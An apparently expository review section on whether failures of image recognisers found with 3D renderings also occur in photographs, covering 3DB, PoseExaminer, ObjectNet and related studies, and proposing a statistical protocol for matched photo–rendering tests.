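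Leclerc and colleagues set up a studio and made a 3D copy of it for 3DB. They modelled the room's geometry and materials from reference pictures and reproduced its lighting with an environment map. They took some objects from YCB, a set of household objects with published 3D models, and bought and scanned the others. They then rendered each object in many poses and positions in the virtual studio and recorded whether ResNet-18 classified it correctly.

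For each object, they chose five renderings that the network had got right and five that it had got wrong. They placed the real object in roughly the same position in the studio. To match the rendering more closely, they used a phone app that laid a translucent copy of it, or only its edges, over the camera's view. In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

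Chance agreement in this experiment is 50%, because half of the renderings were failures by design. If the network's success on photographs had nothing to do with its success on renderings, and it was right on a share q of the photographs, the expected agreement would be

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

for any q. The error-consistency formula from the pose experiments then gives κ = (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. The renderings therefore predicted the network's behaviour on photographs much better than chance.

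Leclerc and colleagues divide the agreement between renderings and photographs into two rates. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renderings whose photographs the network also got right. The negative predictive value is the share of misclassified renderings whose photographs it also got wrong. Because each object has five correctly classified and five misclassified renderings, the overall agreement is the average of the two rates.

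Neither rate measures how many of the network's real failures the simulation would find. Suppose that both are 0.85 and that the network is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen renderings. The expected results are:

| | Photograph right | Photograph wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Rendering wrong | 3 | 17 | 20 |

The network gets 29 photographs wrong, and the simulation flags 17 of these, or 59%. If the network were right on 95 of the 100 renderings, the simulation would flag only 23% of the real failures. This share also depends on the balance between the positive and negative predictive values. With 80 correct renderings, a positive predictive value of 0.95 and a negative one of 0.75, the simulation would flag 79% of the real failures. Swapping the two values would lower this to 49%. Agreement on a balanced set is 85% in all of these cases.

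The experiment is therefore good evidence that failures found in simulation usually also occur with real objects, but it does not show that simulation finds most failures. It also scores each answer only as right or wrong. If the network calls a rendered mug a "bucket" and the photographed mug a "vase", the two results count as agreeing, although different cues may have caused the errors.

Measuring the effect of a factor requires comparing at least two scenes, so the effect is less certain than the result for one scene. If the result for each synthetic scene independently has an 85% chance of matching the result for its photograph, both results in a pair will match only 72% of the time. Leclerc and colleagues did not test matched pairs in the studio, such as the same mug from the same angle with and without coffee.

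The experiments with coffee and animal skins, however, used the virtual studio. The physical test supports the realism of that room and its lighting, but not of the liquids or skins. It provides less support for the background study, in which objects floated in front of downloaded environment maps.

The lower agreement for metallic objects is plausible, but ten photographs per object are too few to confirm it. If the true agreement were 70% for a hammer and 90% for a bowl, the standard error of the difference would be about 17 points, nearly as large as the 20-point difference. The physical test also used only one small network, and other recognisers may respond differently to the same flaws in the renderings.

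### Rendered copies of photographed people

A researcher can also start with photographs and render copies of them. *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) did this for recognisers that estimate the 3D pose and body shape of a person in a picture. It used 3DPW, a set of videos of people doing ordinary things such as walking and sitting, with a 3D body model for each person.

Their program cut the person out of each video, filled the hole with plausible background, and rendered the 3D body in the same place and pose. They chose clothing textures that resembled the original clothes and added patches to replace objects that had partly hidden the person. The table shows the average error in joint position, in millimetres. SPIN and PARE are pose recognisers.

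| Recogniser | Photographs | Rendered copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 96.9 | 93.9 | −3.0 |
| PARE | 82.0 | 79.6 | −2.4 |
| PARE, also trained on 3DPW | 74.5 | 75.8 | +1.3 |

The errors on the two kinds of image are close, and the three recognisers rank in the same order on both. PARE's advantage over SPIN is also nearly the same, at 14.9 mm on photographs and 14.3 mm on the rendered copies. But training PARE on 3DPW reduced its error by 7.5 mm on photographs and only 3.8 mm on the copies, so testing on the copies alone would have underestimated the benefit of that training by about half.

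Some of the similarity may come from errors in the labels. The body models for photographs are estimates, and mistakes in them make a recogniser look worse on photographs than on renderings, whose body models are exact. This could offset a real loss of accuracy caused by rendering. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for another of their measures, the error over the whole body surface, which was up to 4.2 mm lower on the copies. But when the comparison ignores the body's overall position, rotation and size, all three recognisers do slightly worse on the copies, by 0.8 to 2.9 mm.

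Each photograph has its own copy, so correlating the errors across pairs would also show whether the same images are difficult in both sets, which the averages cannot show.

The copies were more realistic than the images in which PoseExaminer searched for unusual failures. In its main search over body poses, PoseExaminer rendered a person of average build in standard clothing on a white background and looked for poses that gave a joint error above 90 mm. For PARE, 75% of the 320 parallel searches found such a pose. The small gap on 3DPW does not show that these failures would occur in photographs, because the search used different poses and backgrounds.

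Liu and colleagues therefore looked for similar poses in AIST++, a collection of dance videos, and found several images on which the recognisers made similar errors. These examples show that some of the failures also occur on real images, but estimating what fraction do would require checking a random sample of the poses that the search had found.

Liu and colleagues obtained broader evidence by training PARE further on renderings of the poses it had failed on, mixed with its original training data. As a control, they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen poses.

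| Training of PARE | Error on 3DPW | Error on dance images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 mm | 99.2 mm |
| With random rendered poses | 79.8 mm | 95.1 mm |
| With failures found by the search | 77.5 mm | 87.4 mm |

Training on the failures helped more on real images than training on random poses, which there would be little reason to expect if the failures had come only from flaws in the rendering. In Sarkar's experiments, by contrast, images aimed at known weaknesses helped less than random ones. The PARE result is still indirect evidence, because the search may have helped mainly by supplying more extreme poses, whether or not PARE had failed on them. The choice of poses clearly mattered. When Liu and colleagues restricted the search to a small range, training on the failures lowered the error on 3DPW to 74.4 mm but raised it on the dance images to 105.1 mm.

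### Matching photographs by hand

Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs of photographs and renderings to check their vehicles and street objects. They found photographs online, removed the object from each with Photoshop, and rendered a similar 3D object in the same pose on the remaining background. They could see differences when they compared the images side by side, but judged most renderings would pass as photographs if shown alone.

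This checks how the renderings look to people, but comparing Inception-v3's predictions for the two images in each pair is more relevant. Visual similarity is also most informative about the poses in the pairs, so if most of the photographs show ordinary views, they provide little evidence of how realistic the rendered underside of an overturned bus looks.

Alcorn and colleagues kept only the 30 best of about 100 3D models, which makes poor rendering a less likely explanation for the later failures. But this selection does not show that 3D models from online shops are generally realistic enough for such tests. It also does not rule out flaws that appear only in unusual poses, because the accuracy check they used to select the models was done on upright objects.

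Alcorn and colleagues also started with photographs of objects in unusual poses that the network had misclassified, and reproduced the poses with their own 3D objects. The photographs show that such failures occur in real images. To estimate how many real failures the renderer can reproduce, they would have needed a random or complete set of misclassified photographs instead of chosen examples.

### Random poses in real homes

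For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home instead of rendering images. The instructions for each photograph randomly assigned one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. An animation on the worker's phone showed a box turning into the required position, and the box stayed on the camera's screen as a guide. After removing about half of the submissions, the researchers had 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object.

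Six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet to models from 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the 113 classes the two datasets share. In a preliminary test with seven people, human accuracy was about 95%. The networks therefore have difficulty with unusual images even when the images are real photographs. The drop is far larger than the 5.2 points Abbas and Deny found on CO3D, for which workers walked around objects without turning them over.

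It is less clear how much each factor contributed. Barbu and colleagues report that accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for the room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. They calculated the room gap by ranking the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy separately for each class, then averaging the results for the best room, the second-best room and so on. They argue that these averages would be fairly uniform if the room did not matter.

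But ranking noisy results creates a gap even if the room has no effect. With about 160 photographs per class, there are about 40 for each room. ResNet-152's accuracy was 29%, so the standard error for one room is about

√(0.29 × 0.71/40) ≈ 7 percentage points.

The best of four such results is, on average, about two standard errors above the worst, so chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 15 points. The gap is probably a little smaller, because results are less noisy for classes that the network almost always or almost never recognises. The same calculation for three camera angles gives about 10 points. Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this bias.

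Barbu and colleagues also say that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if they keep only the better conditions. This result has the same weakness if they used the same photographs to choose the conditions and to measure accuracy.

Other differences between the two collections could explain part of the drop. ObjectNet's workers photographed different objects from those in ImageNet, in different homes and with phone cameras. They could match the requested rotation only to within about 20°, and some objects are harder to turn than others, so pose still varies with class. A worker may also have to hold an object in position, which adds a hand to the picture.

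Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs to test whether the drop in accuracy came from the general look of the images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class and to 50% with 64. They consider this a small improvement compared with other datasets, and conclude that the controlled factors make ObjectNet hard. However, the training photographs had both ObjectNet's unusual poses and its general look, so the improvement does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

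*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises the further objection that the networks received whole scenes containing several objects. A network that answers "bed" for a photograph of a teapot on a bed may have recognised the bed. Cropping the photographs to the labelled object recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a large drop remains.

Keeping the same object in front of the camera gives a cleaner test of one factor than comparing two collections of photographs, where different objects or their owners' choice of pose might explain a difference in accuracy. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator moved objects towards and away from a robot's camera. For the two categories analysed, GoogLeNet made most of its mistakes when the object was far away. This agrees with the loss of accuracy on small rendered objects, although a distant object also shows less detail.

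### Generated and photographed streets

It is harder to make a physical copy of a scene generated by a text-to-image model. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) compares 50 street scenes from Stable Diffusion XL with 50 photographs of Montreal. Twelve residents chose labels for 30 properties of the scenes, such as vegetation, lighting and overall impression. Seven multimodal models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions.

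All seven models agreed less with the residents on the generated scenes than on the photographs, but they ranked in the same order on both. The matching order is encouraging for researchers who want to rank models by overall performance. It does not show that the models would also rank in the same order by sensitivity to a single factor, such as darkness or crowding.

The lower agreement is hard to explain because the photographs and generated images show different places. Even if image quality had no effect, the generated streets may have contained more features that the models find difficult. The residents may also have agreed less with each other about the generated images. Each image had one to three sets of answers, so disagreement could easily change the majority answer and lower every model's score. Comparing the residents' agreement on the two kinds of image would help check this.

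A better comparison would pair each photograph with a generated version of the same street and ask people to label both. Vendrow and colleagues' photographs of a plate with and without food come closer to a controlled test, because they check the specific effect the team had found in generated images.

### A protocol for checking an effect

To check whether a finding about tipped mugs holds in photographs, an experimenter needs four images of each mug: a photograph and a rendering of it upright, and a photograph and a rendering of it on its side. All other conditions should match, including the camera, lighting and contents of the mug. Let r and r′ be 1 if the recogniser correctly labels the upright and tipped photographs, respectively, and 0 otherwise, and let s and s′ be the same for the renderings. For each mug, the error in the measured effect is

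d = (s − s′) − (r − r′).

The average of d over the mugs shows by how many percentage points the renderings overstate or understate the effect. Unlike agreement on separate scenes, this average measures the changing domain gap directly.

The experimenter needs many mugs that vary in shape and material. Suppose that, in each pose, the recogniser is right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both 85% of the time, and that disagreements are independent and equally common in both directions. The variance of d is then 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. With 30 mugs and one set of four images each, the standard error of the average d is √(0.30/30), or 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to confirm a 40-point effect but not to tell whether renderings exaggerate it by 10 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 120 mugs, or somewhat fewer with several views of each.

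The upright images provide the baseline. Mugs that the recogniser gets wrong even when upright should stay in the main results, but the experimenter should also analyse the others separately. The experimenter should also photograph some scenes twice, removing and replacing the mug between shots. If the recogniser's labels for two photographs of the same scene are both right or both wrong only 90% of the time, 85% agreement between a photograph and a rendering is close to the best one could expect.

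People should name the object in each kind of image without seeing the correct label. This identifies poses that hide too much of the object and renderings that do not look like it. Ollikka and colleagues found that people struggled when a rotation pointed the object's long axis towards the viewer or hid an important detail, such as the face of a watch. They also point out that recognising an object in one pose makes it easier to recognise in another, so each participant should see each mug only once, with different participants seeing the other three images. The experimenter can then report the recogniser's results separately for images that people find easy and hard, instead of quietly removing the hard ones.

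To find out how many real failures the simulation misses, the experimenter must also choose some scenes without looking at the recogniser's results on renderings. For example, the experimenter can photograph mugs in random poses and render copies of the photographs that the recogniser gets wrong. The share of these copies that the recogniser also gets wrong estimates the share of real failures that the simulation can find. With 50 such photographs and a true share of 59%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points.

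Starting only from renderings is much less efficient when failures are rare. Suppose the recogniser is right on 95% of renderings, and 85% of its failures on renderings also occur on the matching photographs. If it also fails on the matching photographs for 1% of the renderings it classifies correctly, the renderings reveal 82% of real failures, but if that figure is 5%, they reveal only 47%. Reliably distinguishing 1% from 5% would take a few hundred photographs of scenes whose renderings the recogniser classifies correctly.

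The experimenter should finish adjusting the materials and lights before running the recogniser on the test photographs. Otherwise, they could keep changing the renderer until the recogniser's answers on the renders and photographs agree for those particular mugs. They can use a separate set of objects to make the adjustments. They should also test several recognisers, because the PoseExaminer results show that further training can change the gap even when the architecture stays the same.

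Some objects, such as school buses, are too large or dangerous to photograph in unusual positions, and toy versions would introduce differences in material and detail. A more practical method is to take all the suitable photographs in an existing collection, including those the recogniser gets right, and render a matching copy of each. This limits the test to poses that somebody has photographed, so the evidence for failures in other poses still comes only from renderings.
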